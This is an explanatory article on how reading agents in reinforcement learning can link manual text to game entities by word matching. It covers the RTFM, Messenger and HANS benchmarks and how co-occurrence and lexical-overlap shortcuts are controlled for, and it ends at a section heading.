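# Word matching in agents that read: how to test whether an agent can link text to things it shares no words with

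## How an agent can read by matching words

Some artificial agents act on both an observation of their world and a text about it. The text might be a game manual, software documentation or an order to a robot. To use it, the agent has to connect words with things. If things in the world are labeled with the same words that the text uses, the agent can find a label in the text and use the sentence around it, without having learned what the label refers to. As long as the labels stay the same, its score will look just like that of an agent that has learned what they refer to. Researchers therefore build tests in which the text and the world share no words, and check whether the score changes.

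### Entities, references and manuals

In an example game, a player moves one square at a time on a grid with a dog, a wizard and a queen. One of the three holds a treasure, one kills on contact, and one does nothing. The game shuffles these roles before every round and prints three sentences describing them, such as: "The dog holds the treasure. The wizard is deadly. The queen is harmless." The grid doesn't show the roles, so a player who wins consistently must be getting them from the text.

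An entity is a thing in the agent's world, here the dog, the wizard or the queen. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) defines it slightly more narrowly, as an object that appears as a symbol in the observation. A reference is a word or phrase in a text that stands for an entity. "Wizard", "mage" and "the old man with the staff" can all refer to the same figure. In a talk on the paper, Hanjie and colleagues introduce the problem with a two-entity version of the game above, in which the dog is good and the wizard bad, then the reverse.

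A manual is text that describes how the entities behave, without saying which action to take. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2017) contrasts a description of a red bat that moves from left to right with an order to move towards a wooden door. The description is useful whatever the player's goal is, while the order helps only a player who is trying to reach the door. Like an agent reading a manual, though, a robot told to "find a pillow" must work out which object the word "pillow" refers to.

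Grounding is the solution to that problem: linking a reference in the text to the entity it picks out in the world.

### The hidden map

Formally, an agent is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A policy that depends only on the observation has the form $\pi(a \mid o)$, where $a$ is an action and $o$ the observation. A reading agent has the form $\pi(a \mid o, Z)$, where $Z$ is the set of descriptions in the manual. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019), the usual way to build a reading agent is to turn both the text and the observation into vectors and let the policy depend on both. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

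Hanjie and colleagues add one more object, a map $M$ from each description to the entity it describes. In the small game, $M$ sends "The wizard is deadly" to the wizard. The agent never sees $M$ or the rules that determine how the world changes and what rewards the agent receives.

To win, the agent has to work out $M$ and respond to "deadly" by keeping away. A test can be hard even when $M$ is trivial, because the sentences may be long or the plan may need several pieces of information at once. Such a test is still useful, but a win is evidence about how well the agent uses the descriptions and hardly any evidence about grounding.

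Test designers have treated the map in three ways:

- Identical names. The grid cell contains the word "wizard" and so does the manual. This is the set-up of the game RTFM, from Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*.
- A map supplied by the designer. Narasimhan and colleagues align each description with its entity and attach the description's vector directly to the vector for that entity's cell, so the agent has nothing to work out.
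- Disjoint symbols. The observation contains codes that have nothing in common with the vocabulary of the text. The wizard is, say, number 7. Hanjie and colleagues built their game Messenger this way.

When the symbols for entities share no words with the manual, the agent can still learn which symbol stands for which entity, but it has to act to find out. If it walks into number 7 and dies, and the only deadly thing in the manual is the wizard, then number 7 is the wizard. When the names are identical, the agent can skip this step by using lexical overlap, the presence of the same words (or pieces of words) in two inputs that it must connect. The word-matching shortcut is the habit of relying on lexical overlap to connect text to entities, so that the agent fails when the overlap is removed.

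Many programs fall between these cases. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) had an agent play the strategy game Civilization II with the official manual as its guide. Of the 256 text labels in the game, 135 also occur in the manual, and the agent had hand-built features that switched on when a sentence shared a word with the current labels. It won 53.7% of games within 100 steps with the overlap and 49.0% without it. The standard error on the 53.7% is 3.5 points, so chance could produce a gap of this size. The small gap is perhaps unsurprising, as the shared labels made up only 3.2% of the words in the manual. The effect can be far larger when the text names every entity.

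### Matching before any training

The following calculation is an illustration, not the result of an experiment. Give every word a random vector of length 1 in 100 dimensions, which is roughly what a network has before training. Let each of the three sentences have the vector of the name in it: dog, wizard or queen. The agent takes the vector $q$ of an entity on the grid, computes its dot product with each sentence vector $k_j$, and multiplies by 10. A function called the softmax turns the three scores into weights that add up to 1:

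$$w_j = \frac{e^{10\, q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{10\, q \cdot k_i}}$$

(Attention, the mechanism by which most language models and many reading agents select what to use from a text, does essentially this with learned vectors.)

If the grid cell contains the word "wizard", $q$ is identical to the vector of the wizard sentence. The dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1, so that sentence scores 10 after the multiplication by 10. The other two score near 0, because random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives the typical size of their dot product as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. That is 0.1 here, so the other two scores are typically about 1 above or below 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and $e^0$ is 1, the wizard sentence gets more than 99.9% of the weight in almost every draw.

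This matching works before any training, even for words that are new to the agent. If a designer adds a basilisk to both the grid and the manual, its new random vector will match itself as well as the old ones do. Testing on new names may therefore not test grounding, even though it sounds like a demanding test of generalization.

If the word on the grid is replaced with a code whose vector is unrelated to any word, the three scores are random. Over many draws they average about 0, and each sentence gets about a third of the weight. In a single draw the split might be 62, 27 and 11 per cent, but which sentence gets the most weight is a matter of chance. The agent is guessing until it learns from rewards that this code goes with "wizard", and it has to learn the match for every other code in the same way.

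This set-up makes matching look a bit easier than it is, because real sentences contain more than a name. If the vector of an eight-word sentence is the average of eight random word vectors, the right sentence scores only about 1.25 and gets roughly 64% of the weight. That is still well above chance (one third). The agent then has to learn to pay more attention to names, and this is the same for all entities.

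### Why pretrained vectors soften the drop

Random vectors make every pair of different words equally unrelated, but vectors trained on large amounts of text put words that occur in similar contexts close together. Suppose the grid contains "mage" and the manual uses "wizard" instead. Suppose also that the vector for "mage" has a dot product of 0.6 with "wizard", 0.4 with "queen" and 0.3 with "dog". (These values are also invented.) The scores are then 6, 4 and 3, and the wizard sentence gets about 84% of the weight, so the agent loses some certainty but keeps most of its ability to find the sentence.

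Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, measured something close to this. Their agent stood in a simulated 3D room with two objects, read an instruction such as "Find a pillow", and had to lift the right one, so random choice would succeed 50% of the time. It trained on 80 nouns. At test time the researchers swapped each noun for a synonym that had never appeared in the agent's training texts, such as "cushion" for "pillow".

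An agent with random word vectors fell from 86% on the training instructions to 49% on the synonyms, which is chance level. An agent with pretrained word vectors fell from 89% to 62%. One with BERT, a pretrained language model whose vector for a word also depends on the sentence around it, fell from 93% to 77%. The gain from BERT is much clearer than the gain from pretrained word vectors, since a similar network without any pretraining reached 57% on the synonyms.

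This agent saw images, so it couldn't match strings between the text and the world. During training it had learned to connect "pillow" with a kind of object, and "cushion" was close enough in meaning to "pillow" that part of the connection carried over. This can't happen with a disjoint symbol such as number 7, which has no position in a space of word meanings until the agent gives it one.

How much pretrained language helps also depends on whether the agent is given the map between text and entities. Narasimhan and colleagues gave their agents this map and found that pretrained word vectors led to equal or worse performance. Hanjie and colleagues found a pretrained language model critical, because their manuals refer to one entity in many ways ("airplane", "jet", "flying machine").

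### Shared strings and familiar meanings

Two properties of a name are easy to run together here. One is whether the same string appears in both the text and the world. The other is whether the agent already has a use for the word from earlier training. They can vary independently:

| | Familiar words | Made-up words |
|---|---|---|
| Same string on both sides | "wizard" in the manual, "wizard" on the grid | "zorp" in the manual, "zorp" on the grid |
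| Different strings | "wizard" in the manual, "mage" on the grid | "zorp" in the manual, "melk" on the grid |

In a consistent renaming, a designer might replace "wizard" with "zorp" everywhere. This removes the word's meaning but doesn't affect string matching. If the score drops, the agent was relying on what it knew about wizards. If the score holds, the agent may be good at learning what a zorp does from the manual, or it may only be good at finding the string "zorp".

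Swapping in a synonym on one side does the reverse, removing the shared string but keeping the meaning. A capable language model may therefore succeed without learning anything new about the world. Using a nonce word, a made-up word with no meaning, as a control shows how much of that success came from the meaning. If "melk" replaces "mage", only an agent that learns the link some other way will still find the wizard sentence.

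Language models appear to have partly separate mechanisms for handling strings and meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads copy one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, while others carry the meaning of a whole word. The researchers gave the model Llama-2-7b lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms. They disabled each kind of head in turn by replacing its output with an average.

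Without the token-copying heads, the model failed to copy nonsense but could still translate and produce synonyms. Without the meaning heads, translation and synonyms suffered while verbatim copying did not. Copying ordinary English words survived either operation, since the model could do it by either route. (The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models in the study, and for words that consist of a single token.)

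This study looked at copying lists, not at agents acting in a world, but its English result applies fairly directly to the top-left cell of the table, where most ordinary benchmarks fall. When the words are shared and familiar, an agent can succeed by matching strings or by matching meanings, and no one can tell from its score which it did.

### Other ways to succeed without reading properly

Removing the shared words blocks one shortcut and leaves several others open.

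The co-occurrence shortcut is to infer what a word refers to from how often it appears alongside an entity, without interacting with the entity. Suppose the grid shows entities as codes. One round has the codes 4, 7 and 9 and a manual about a dog, a wizard and a queen. The next has 2, 5 and 7 and a manual about a thief, a ship and a wizard. Only 7 and "wizard" appear in both rounds, so an agent can pair them by counting. Hanjie and colleagues liken the method to early statistical machine translation, which aligned words across languages in a similar way. Their remedy is to have some entities always appear together. If the dog, the wizard and the queen never appear apart, each name occurs equally often with each code, and a tally can't show which name belongs to which code. The pairing the shortcut produces is correct, but the agent gets it from the way the designer composed the rounds, and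 it may not work for a word or combination that the tally doesn't cover.

A memorised role is a fixed belief from training about what an entity does, which the agent uses in place of the text. If the queen was harmless in every training round, an agent can learn to walk past her without consulting the sentence about her. It will do well on new layouts and new wordings, including "the monarch is harmless", so changing the vocabulary won't expose it. It will fail when the roles change and the queen becomes deadly.

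An agent may also ignore the text. Luketina and colleagues point out that full instructions are often unnecessary for solving the task, even if they speed up learning. An agent doesn't need to read if it can explore for long enough and the game's rules don't change.

The Civilization II experiment suggests how much an agent can improve without intelligible text. The comparable agent with no manual won 26.1% of games. Branavan and colleagues' full agent won 53.7% with the real manual and 40.3% with all the manual's words in random order, so the scrambled manual gave about half the improvement. The researchers included it to check whether a bigger network accounted for the gain, and evidently the network accounted for a good part. But the scrambled manual still contained the 135 labels that appear in both the game and the real manual, so matching words may also have contributed.

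### The lexical overlap heuristic

The idea that word overlap can be mistaken for understanding predates these games and comes from work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) described the lexical overlap heuristic of assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. They credited earlier observations of it to Dasgupta et al. (2018) and Naik et al. (2018). The heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing.

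Models could easily learn this word-matching heuristic from a standard training set, in which McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. They built a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, half of which break the heuristic or one of two narrower versions of it. Four models that did well on the ordinary test scored below 10% on most of the pairs where the heuristic fails, though guessing would give 50%. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data corrected most of these errors, which suggests that they came more from the data than from the models' design.

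Later models have a mixed record. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 got 100% of the pairs right where the basic overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, but only 73.5% where a version based on contiguous strings of words does. In *UNMASK* (2026), a conventionally trained BERT still averages 9.5% accuracy on the first kind of pair.

Including examples in the prompt can improve or worsen a model's results. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) saw large improvements when they gave Llama 3.1 and Mistral models a few examples. But Yuan and colleagues saw the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 fall from 40.7% to 3.6%. One plausible reason is that Yuan and colleagues took their examples from the ordinary data, where word overlap is a good guide to the answer, though the models also differed.

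The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that overlap shortcuts tend to appear in tasks with two inputs, such as inference and question answering. An agent with a manual also has two inputs, but the shortcut fails differently. In HANS, the shared words point to the wrong answer, whereas in a game whose names match those in the manual, they always point to the right sentence, so the agent's dependence on them goes unnoticed until they are removed.

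## Two benchmarks that supply the link between word and thing

RTFM and the transfer experiments of Narasimhan and colleagues are both hard tests of reading, but neither requires the agent to find out which word goes with which thing. RTFM uses identical names in the text and the environment, and the transfer experiments give the agent a ready-made map from words to things.

### From the Order of the Forest to the fanatical sword

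RTFM is short for Read to Fight Monsters. The agent moves around a grid with two monsters and two items, and receives a goal, a document of rules and a list of what it is carrying. In the main example from Zhong and colleagues, the goal is "Defeat the Order of the Forest". The grid holds a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and a second item that works only on the bat. Each cell contains these words as text. To win, the agent must:

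1. find the target team in the goal (the Order of the Forest)
2. find the team's members in the document (goblin, jaguar and lynx)
3. see which of them is on the grid, and its element (a goblin, fire)
4. find the modifiers that beat fire in the document (fanatical and shimmering)
5. see which of those is on the grid (the fanatical sword)
6. pick up the sword
7. attack the goblin.

The agent can carry only one item at a time. It loses if it attacks the bat, or if it attacks the goblin without the sword. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for partial progress.

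The game draws new teams and weaknesses for every episode, from more than 2 million possible sets of rules. No assignment of monster, team, modifier and element appears in both training and evaluation, so memorising roles during training does not help the agent in evaluation.

The first five steps are lookups, though, and the agent can do each of them by matching strings. "Order of the Forest" links the goal to a sentence in the document, and "goblin" links that sentence to a cell on the grid. "Fire" links the cell to another sentence, and "fanatical" links that sentence to the sword. A short program could follow this chain without any information about goblins. It wouldn't even need to distinguish "beat" from "are weak against", because every sentence about an element lists only the modifiers that work against it.

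*Grid-to-Graph* (2021) built part of such a program. It used the grammar behind RTFM's documents to express their content as relations, such as "fanatical beats fire", and gave these to an agent. But an agent that learns from rewards starts without such a program and has to discover the whole chain from wins and losses, which is why RTFM is difficult.

### One set of word vectors

Zhong and colleagues built a model called txt2π for the game ("text to policy", as π is the usual symbol for a policy). It represents each word as a vector of 30 numbers, and the vector for a grid cell starts as the sum of the vectors for the words in it:

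$$v_{\text{cell}} = e_{\text{fire}} + e_{\text{goblin}}$$

The model adds the cell's horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. It also represents the document with word vectors, so "goblin" in a sentence and "goblin" on the grid start in the same vector space. Hanjie and colleagues describe this as essentially giving the model the grounding upfront.

The model then uses attention to read the document in two ways. A summary of the goal serves as one query, which picks out text about the target team. A summary of the grid serves as another, which picks out text about whatever is there. The results pass through five layers in which text and grid modify each other. In one direction, the layer computes

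$$V = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1+\gamma) * \mathrm{Conv}(X) + \beta\big)$$

where $X$ is the grid, $\mathrm{Conv}$ combines neighboring cells, $\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negative values to zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers that the model computes from the text. The text can thus amplify some features of the grid and suppress others. In the other direction, the grid does the same to the text.

An earlier model, FiLM, has only the first direction. It must summarize the document without using the goal or the grid to decide what matters, which is a serious disadvantage when most of the document is about other monsters.

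Matching is less immediate in txt2π than in the calculation with random vectors above, because the document passes through a recurrent network before the dot product and the grid passes through a learned transformation. "Goblin" in the document therefore needn't match "goblin" in the grid when training begins. But the model can in principle learn one transformation that lines up every word with itself.

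Zhong and colleagues also looked at where the trained model attends. The goal query consistently attended to the clause with the target team, and the grid queries focused on text near monsters and modifiers, particularly those present on the grid. This is good evidence that the model uses the relevant parts of the document, but it does little to show how the model finds them, because an agent that only matched strings would attend to the same places.

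### What the win rates mean

In the simplest variant, monsters stand still, each team has one monster and each element has one effective modifier. Steps 3 and 5 become unnecessary. The models had these average win rates on rules they had not seen in training:

| Model | 6×6 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 83% | 66% |
| FiLM | 49% | 32% |
| Convolutional network | 25% | 13% |

With two monsters and two items, an agent that picks both at random should win about a quarter of its games, as the convolutional network does on the small grid. An agent that attacks the right monster with a random item should win about half. Zhong and colleagues saw this behavior in three cut-down versions of txt2π, all of which won 49% on the small grid. FiLM also won 49%, which suggests that it was doing the same. If so, FiLM could use part of the document, and txt2π did better because it could also work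 out which item to use.

The 83% has a standard deviation of 21 points over five runs, so some runs may have been stuck at the halfway policy while others almost always won. Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) later reached 99.2% on this variant in *SILG*, a collection of five language games, using a related model with a memory of earlier steps. Adding the memory raised the score from 88.8%, even though the current grid and text already determine the right move. They suggest that the memory keeps the agent from repeating the same actions. At least some of the losses were probably due to poor control rather than poor reading.

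They also tried adding BERT, which didn't improve the results on RTFM. They think this may be because a general language model is of little use for fantasy words such as "shaman" and "goblin". Another reason may be that RTFM has only one name for each thing, so an agent has little need to know synonyms.

### Harder rules and new symbols

The full game adds moving monsters, which step towards the agent 60% of the time and otherwise move at random. It also has several monsters per team and several modifiers per element, and its sentences come from human-written templates. An agent that starts on this version from scratch wins 23% of games, no better than random choices. Zhong and colleagues therefore added one complication at a time and carried the best-performing stage forward. These are the win rates on the training rules, all on the 6×6 grid:

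| Variant | From scratch | After the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84% | |
| Moving monsters | 26% | 85% |
| Moving monsters and larger groups | 23% | 77% |
| All three complications | 23% | 65% |

On unseen rules, the final agent won 55% of full games on both grid sizes. Further training on the larger grid raised its win rate to 61% on the training rules, but it won only 43% on unseen ones. Human players win consistently. The 55% average is barely above what an agent would get by fighting the right monster with a random item, but runs differed widely. The better policies won about 80% of full games, reliably fetching the right item and avoiding the distractor, while the weaker ones sometimes picked up the wrong item or evaded monsters until time ran out.

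Of the three complications, the templates hurt performance least on their own. An agent trained from scratch with only the templates won 45% of the time, against about 25% with only one of the others. The templates vary the wording around the names but not the names themselves, so a goblin is always called "goblin". The result is consistent with an agent that relies on names to locate information in the document, but it could also mean that 32 templates don't add much variety.

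Zhong and colleagues ran a side experiment that comes closer to testing names. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the document might contain the rules "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a", while the grid contained a "b goblin" and three items marked a, b and c. Some of the later games used new letters. Agents trained on the old letters learned the new games faster than agents starting from scratch. Letters have no prior meaning to show which beats which, so the agents must have carried over something about how to use the rules. But each letter was the same in the document and on the grid, so string matching still worked.

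Later work on RTFM has mostly improved the agent and kept the entity names. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports gains of up to 30% in generalization across RTFM and Messenger. Its agent replaces each entity with a learned summary, ideally something like "enemy", and training penalizes summaries that reveal which entity they came from. This is meant to stop the agent from memorising roles, but it doesn't prevent word matching, because the agent still uses the entity's name as the query when it looks for the relevant text. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021) also keeps the grid of text. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still describes RTFM as a benchmark for agents that learn from language instructions.

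### Descriptions attached by the designer

Narasimhan and colleagues asked whether text could help an agent move from one game to another. The player avoids spiders in Bomberman and scorpions in Boulderchase. The creatures have different symbols, so an agent moving between the games would normally have to discover the danger again. If both creatures are described as chasing the player, the agent could use what it learned about the first description to handle the second.

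The researchers showed people videos of the games and asked them to describe individual entities. If a cell contains entity $o_i$ with description $z_i$, the agent receives

$$\phi_i = [\,v_{o_i};\, v_{z_i}\,]$$

where $v_{o_i}$ is a vector for the entity's symbol, $v_{z_i}$ is a vector for its description, and the semicolon means that one follows the other. An entity without a description gets zeros in the second half. The symbols never repeat across games, so in a new game $v_{o_i}$ starts out random and only the description can bring in knowledge about an entity.

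The rest of the agent is a network that imitates planning, by repeatedly estimating how valuable each cell is from the cells around it. The cleanest comparison is with the same kind of network transferred without text. "Early" in the table means the first 50,000 steps in the new game, and "final" means after learning has leveled off:

| Transfer | Early reward, no text | Early reward, with text | Final reward, no text | Final reward, with text |
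|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends & Enemies to a faster version | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Friends & Enemies to Freeway | −0.32 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bomberman to Boulderchase | 3.77 | 5.37 | 12.22 | 12.08 |

In all three cases, text improved the agent's early scores but made almost no difference to its final scores. The gain on Freeway is uncertain because the early scores without text varied widely between runs. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if descriptions give the agent facts that it would eventually learn without them.

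The descriptions in the last two transfers shared only 18% and 20% of their vocabulary across the two games. These percentages measure word overlap between the two games' texts, not between a text and its world.

A smaller demonstration shows more directly that the agent used the words. Narasimhan and colleagues placed an unfamiliar entity on the grid and plotted the network's values for the cells around it. Without a description, the values were uninformative. They rose when the researchers described the entity as friendly and fell when they described it as an enemy, before the agent had interacted with it. So the agent had learned what some descriptions imply for its rewards.

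The symbol vector was also important. When the agent had only the description, its average reward on the transfer to the faster version of Friends & Enemies fell from 1.32 to 0.86. Presumably the descriptions leave things out, and a separate vector for each entity lets the agent learn the rest by playing.

### The missing renaming experiment

The two benchmarks are good evidence that agents can combine several facts from a document and apply what they read to new rules or new games. They can't show that an agent learned what a name refers to, and neither group set out to test that. Zhong and colleagues wanted agents to cope with unfamiliar rules by reading. Narasimhan and colleagues left learning the mapping between descriptions and entities for future work. Victor Zhong, the first author of RTFM, also co-wrote Messenger. The talk by Hanjie and colleagues labels RTFM "Lexical Overlap" and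 Narasimhan and colleagues' work "Oracle Mapping".

An obvious test would be to train an agent on RTFM and then rename the entities in the document only. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the claim that txt2π depends on shared words is an inference from the design of the game and the model. The inference is strong, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Txt2π's very low scores on unseen Messenger games can't replace this test, because the two games differ in much more than the names of their entities.

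An agent that matched strings perfectly and did nothing else would win about half its games if all the monsters had new names in the document. It would have to guess which monster to attack, but it could still look up the right item for the one it chose. If the modifiers had new names too, it would win about a quarter. In the set-up of Narasimhan and colleagues, the same change should do little harm because each description would still be attached to the right entity, so continued success there wouldn't be evidence of grounding either.

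A drop on RTFM would be hard to interpret, because an agent that had learned what "goblin" refers to would also fail on a new name it had never had a chance to learn. A fairer test would keep the new names fixed and let the agent continue to play. Another would replace the names with synonyms, but Hanjie and colleagues point out that "goblin" has few.

They give further reasons for not adapting RTFM. Replacing the words on the grid with codes would require the agent to learn codes for attributes such as "fire" as well as for monsters, while working out a long chain of steps. Even in their own game, which needs much simpler reasoning, agents could not learn the harder stages without starting on an easier one. RTFM also shows the agent every combination of entities during training, so the agent could still use the co-occurrence shortcut.

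## Messenger: a game whose symbols share nothing with its manual

Hanjie and colleagues built a new game, Messenger, instead of adapting RTFM. Its grid contains codes rather than the ordinary English words used in its manual, so the agent has to learn by playing which word goes with which code. For half of the entities, the agent also can't work this out by counting how often a word and a code appear together.

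### The courier's task

The world is a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The player can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and it interacts with an entity by entering its cell. There are twelve entities: an airplane, a bird, a dog, a fish, a mage, an orb, a queen, a robot, a scientist, a ship, a sword and a thief. In the basic game three of them appear at a time, one in each role:

- the enemy, which the player must avoid
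- the message, which the player must pick up
- the goal, where the player must deliver the message.

Picking up the message earns a reward of 0.5, and delivering it earns 1. The player loses and receives −1 if it reaches the goal without the message or meets the enemy. In training, Hanjie and colleagues also gave −1 for running out of time. The player's symbol changes on pickup, so the agent can always see whether it has the message.

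Each entity also has a movement type, which determines whether it chases the player, flees or stays still. Moving entities travel at half the player's speed, so a competent player can outrun an enemy or catch a fleeing message.

Hanjie and colleagues call each assignment of entities to roles a game. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 games, each with six ways to distribute the three movement types, which makes 7,920 variants. Two games can look identical, with a dog, a queen and a ship in the same cells and moving in the same way, even though the dog is the goal in one and the enemy in the other. Before its first contact with an entity, the agent can learn which game it is in only from the manual.

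Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, found two ways the program departs from these rules. The player can collide with an entity in another cell, and in the hardest stage a collision with two enemies loses the player 2 points instead of 1. They thought neither made much difference to how an agent should play.

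### Three stages

The game comes in three stages of increasing difficulty:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities on the grid | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Descriptions in the manual | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Movement | none | yes | yes |
| Step limit in training | 4 | 64 | 128 |
| Enough to link a description to its entity | name | name | name and movement |

In stage 1, the player starts in the center, with the entities two steps away. In 20% of rounds it already has the message and must go to the goal. In the rest, it must go to the message. The reward is 1 for the right choice and -1 for anything else. The player has almost nothing to plan, so this stage comes closest of the three to testing grounding alone. An agent that walked to a random entity would be right a third of the time.

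Stage 2 is the full courier's task. Every training round has one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stays still. The test adds other mixtures, such as two chasers. An alternative test keeps the training mixture, so researchers can check whether an agent fails because it misread the roles or because it can't handle the new movements. Nguyen and Lee point out that the agent doesn't need to use movement to link a description to an entity in this stage. Knowing that the message will flee helps the agent chase it, but the name in the description is enough to identify the entity.

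This stops being true in stage 3, where the message and the goal each have a double, an enemy with the same symbol and name that moves differently. The manual might describe one dog that approaches and is the goal, and another that runs away and is deadly. Both dogs have the same symbol on the grid, so the agent must watch which one approaches. The sixth description is a decoy that matches nothing on the grid. It uses the enemy's name but gives a different movement and a harmless role.

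### Codes on the grid and free prose in the manual

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists the codes: the airplane is 2, the mage 3, the dog 4, the bird 5, the fish 6, and so on up to the sword at 13. The codes share nothing with the words in the manual, but they stay the same in every round, so whatever the agent learns about 4 remains useful.

The researchers collected the manual's text in two rounds on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. In the first round, workers paraphrased sentences about an entity and its role, but left the words for the entity and role unchanged, along with an adjective such as "dangerous". The researchers replaced those words with blanks to make 82 templates, then filled the blanks from short lists of three names for each entity, and three words and three adjectives for each role. One template could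 express "the bird is the enemy" in 27 ways.

In the second round, workers paraphrased the filled templates freely. The researchers limited each worker to 36 responses, and 297 people took part. The result was 5,316 descriptions, an average of 443 per entity. The vocabulary has 1,125 words and a manual is 30 to 60 words long, according to Princeton University's lecture slides *Language Grounding* (2022).

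Many workers invented names, so most entities have five or more. The airplane is also a "jet", an "airliner" and a "flying machine", the dog a "mongrel" and the thief a "crook". The wording for roles varies too, and one worker called the secret message "top-secret paperwork". The researchers changed everything to lower case but didn't correct mistakes, such as "fleeing plan" for "fleeing plane". A copy of the game's documentation, ecosyste.ms' *Messenger-EMMA* (2021), says that some descriptions contain no useful information, though the agent can usually work out what to do from the others.

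The codes make string matching impossible. If the grid contained the word "airplane" instead, synonyms would make string matching less effective, but it would still work for every sentence that used that word. The synonyms also require the agent to connect many references to one code, and to distinguish "flying machine", which is the airplane, from "winged creature", which is the bird.

People who play the game don't face this problem, because their version of the grid shows the first two letters of each entity's name, such as "AI" for the airplane. Human scores therefore show how hard the task is for someone who already knows which symbol stands for which entity.

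### Counting words against codes

Disjoint symbols are not enough to force an agent to learn the map by acting, because of the co-occurrence shortcut. Take four entities that appear in every possible combination: the queen (12), the thief (8), the ship (9) and the robot (11). There are four ways to choose three of them. Suppose the agent sees one round of each and keeps a tally of which names were in the manual while which codes were on the grid:

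| | 12 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "queen" | **3** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "thief" | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 |
| "ship" | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| "robot" | 2 | 2 | 2 | **3** |

The queen is in three of the four rounds, so "queen" and 12 appear together three times. The thief is in only two of those rounds, so "queen" and 8 appear together twice. The agent takes the highest count in each row and gets the whole map right without making a move.

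Hanjie and colleagues call games of this kind multi-combination games. In Messenger, six entities combine freely in training: the four above, plus the airplane and the scientist. If each of their 20 possible trios appears once, a name appears with its own code 10 times and with any other code only 4 times, so the signal is stronger than in the small table.

The same method works on whole sentences. For a word $t$ and an entity $e$, let $C(t,e)$ be the number of times they have occurred together. The share of $e$'s count that belongs to $t$ is

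$$P(t \mid e) = \frac{C(t,e)}{\sum_{t'} C(t',e)}$$

where the sum runs over every word $t'$ in the vocabulary. Multiplying these shares over all the words of a description gives a score for each entity on the grid, and the description goes to an entity with a high score. Words such as "the" hardly affect the result because they occur about equally often with everything. Hanjie and colleagues built an agent that reads in this way, as a check on how far counting can go.

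Now take the dog (4), the bird (5) and the fish (6), which in training always appear together and never with anything else. After four rounds the tally is:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "bird" | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "fish" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

More rounds raise all nine counts together. From the counts, an agent can tell that "dog" belongs to 4, 5 or 6 and not to 12, but there are six ways to pair the three names with the three codes, and all six fit equally well. Games like this, in which the same three things always appear together, are called single-combination games. The other fixed trio is the mage, the orb and the sword. Hanjie and colleagues argue that such groups are realistic, since some things rarely occur together, such as an airplane and a sword, while others may occur only with each other.

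### How a reward breaks the tie

One stage 1 round has a dog, a bird and a fish. According to the manual, the dog is the goal, the bird has the message and the fish is the enemy. The player starts with the message, so it needs to reach the goal. It has no way to choose between the codes, so it guesses, walks into code 4 and receives a reward of 1.

Only the goal gives that reward to a player with the message, so 4 must be the goal, and therefore the dog. Two of the six pairings remain, and they differ only in whether the bird is 5 or 6. If the reward had been −1, 4 would have been the bird or the fish, and four pairings would have remained. After the success with the dog, one successful round in which the player has to find the bird would complete the map.

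This reasoning assumes that the agent already understands "goal". It can't learn that word from a tally, because every manual describes one enemy, one message and one goal. It has to learn the role words from rewards too, but these words are the same in all games, so it can presumably learn them largely from the entities that combine freely. Instead of going through the pairings one by one, a neural network adjusts its weights a little after each reward, and it needs a great many rounds to reach the same result.

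Hanjie and colleagues conclude that the agent must ground the fixed trios entirely through interaction. That is clearly right for stage 1, where nothing moves, but in stage 2 an agent could also learn by watching. If the manual mentions a fleeing dog and only symbol 4 is running away, the agent can infer that 4 is the dog without touching it. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a made-up word: if a video's caption says the Ziff is chasing the player, someone who knows what chasing is can work out what "the Ziff" refers to. An agent that did this would still be connecting language to events in the world rather than matching strings, but equal counts of names and codes don't prove that it learned from its own actions.

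### Roles held back for the test

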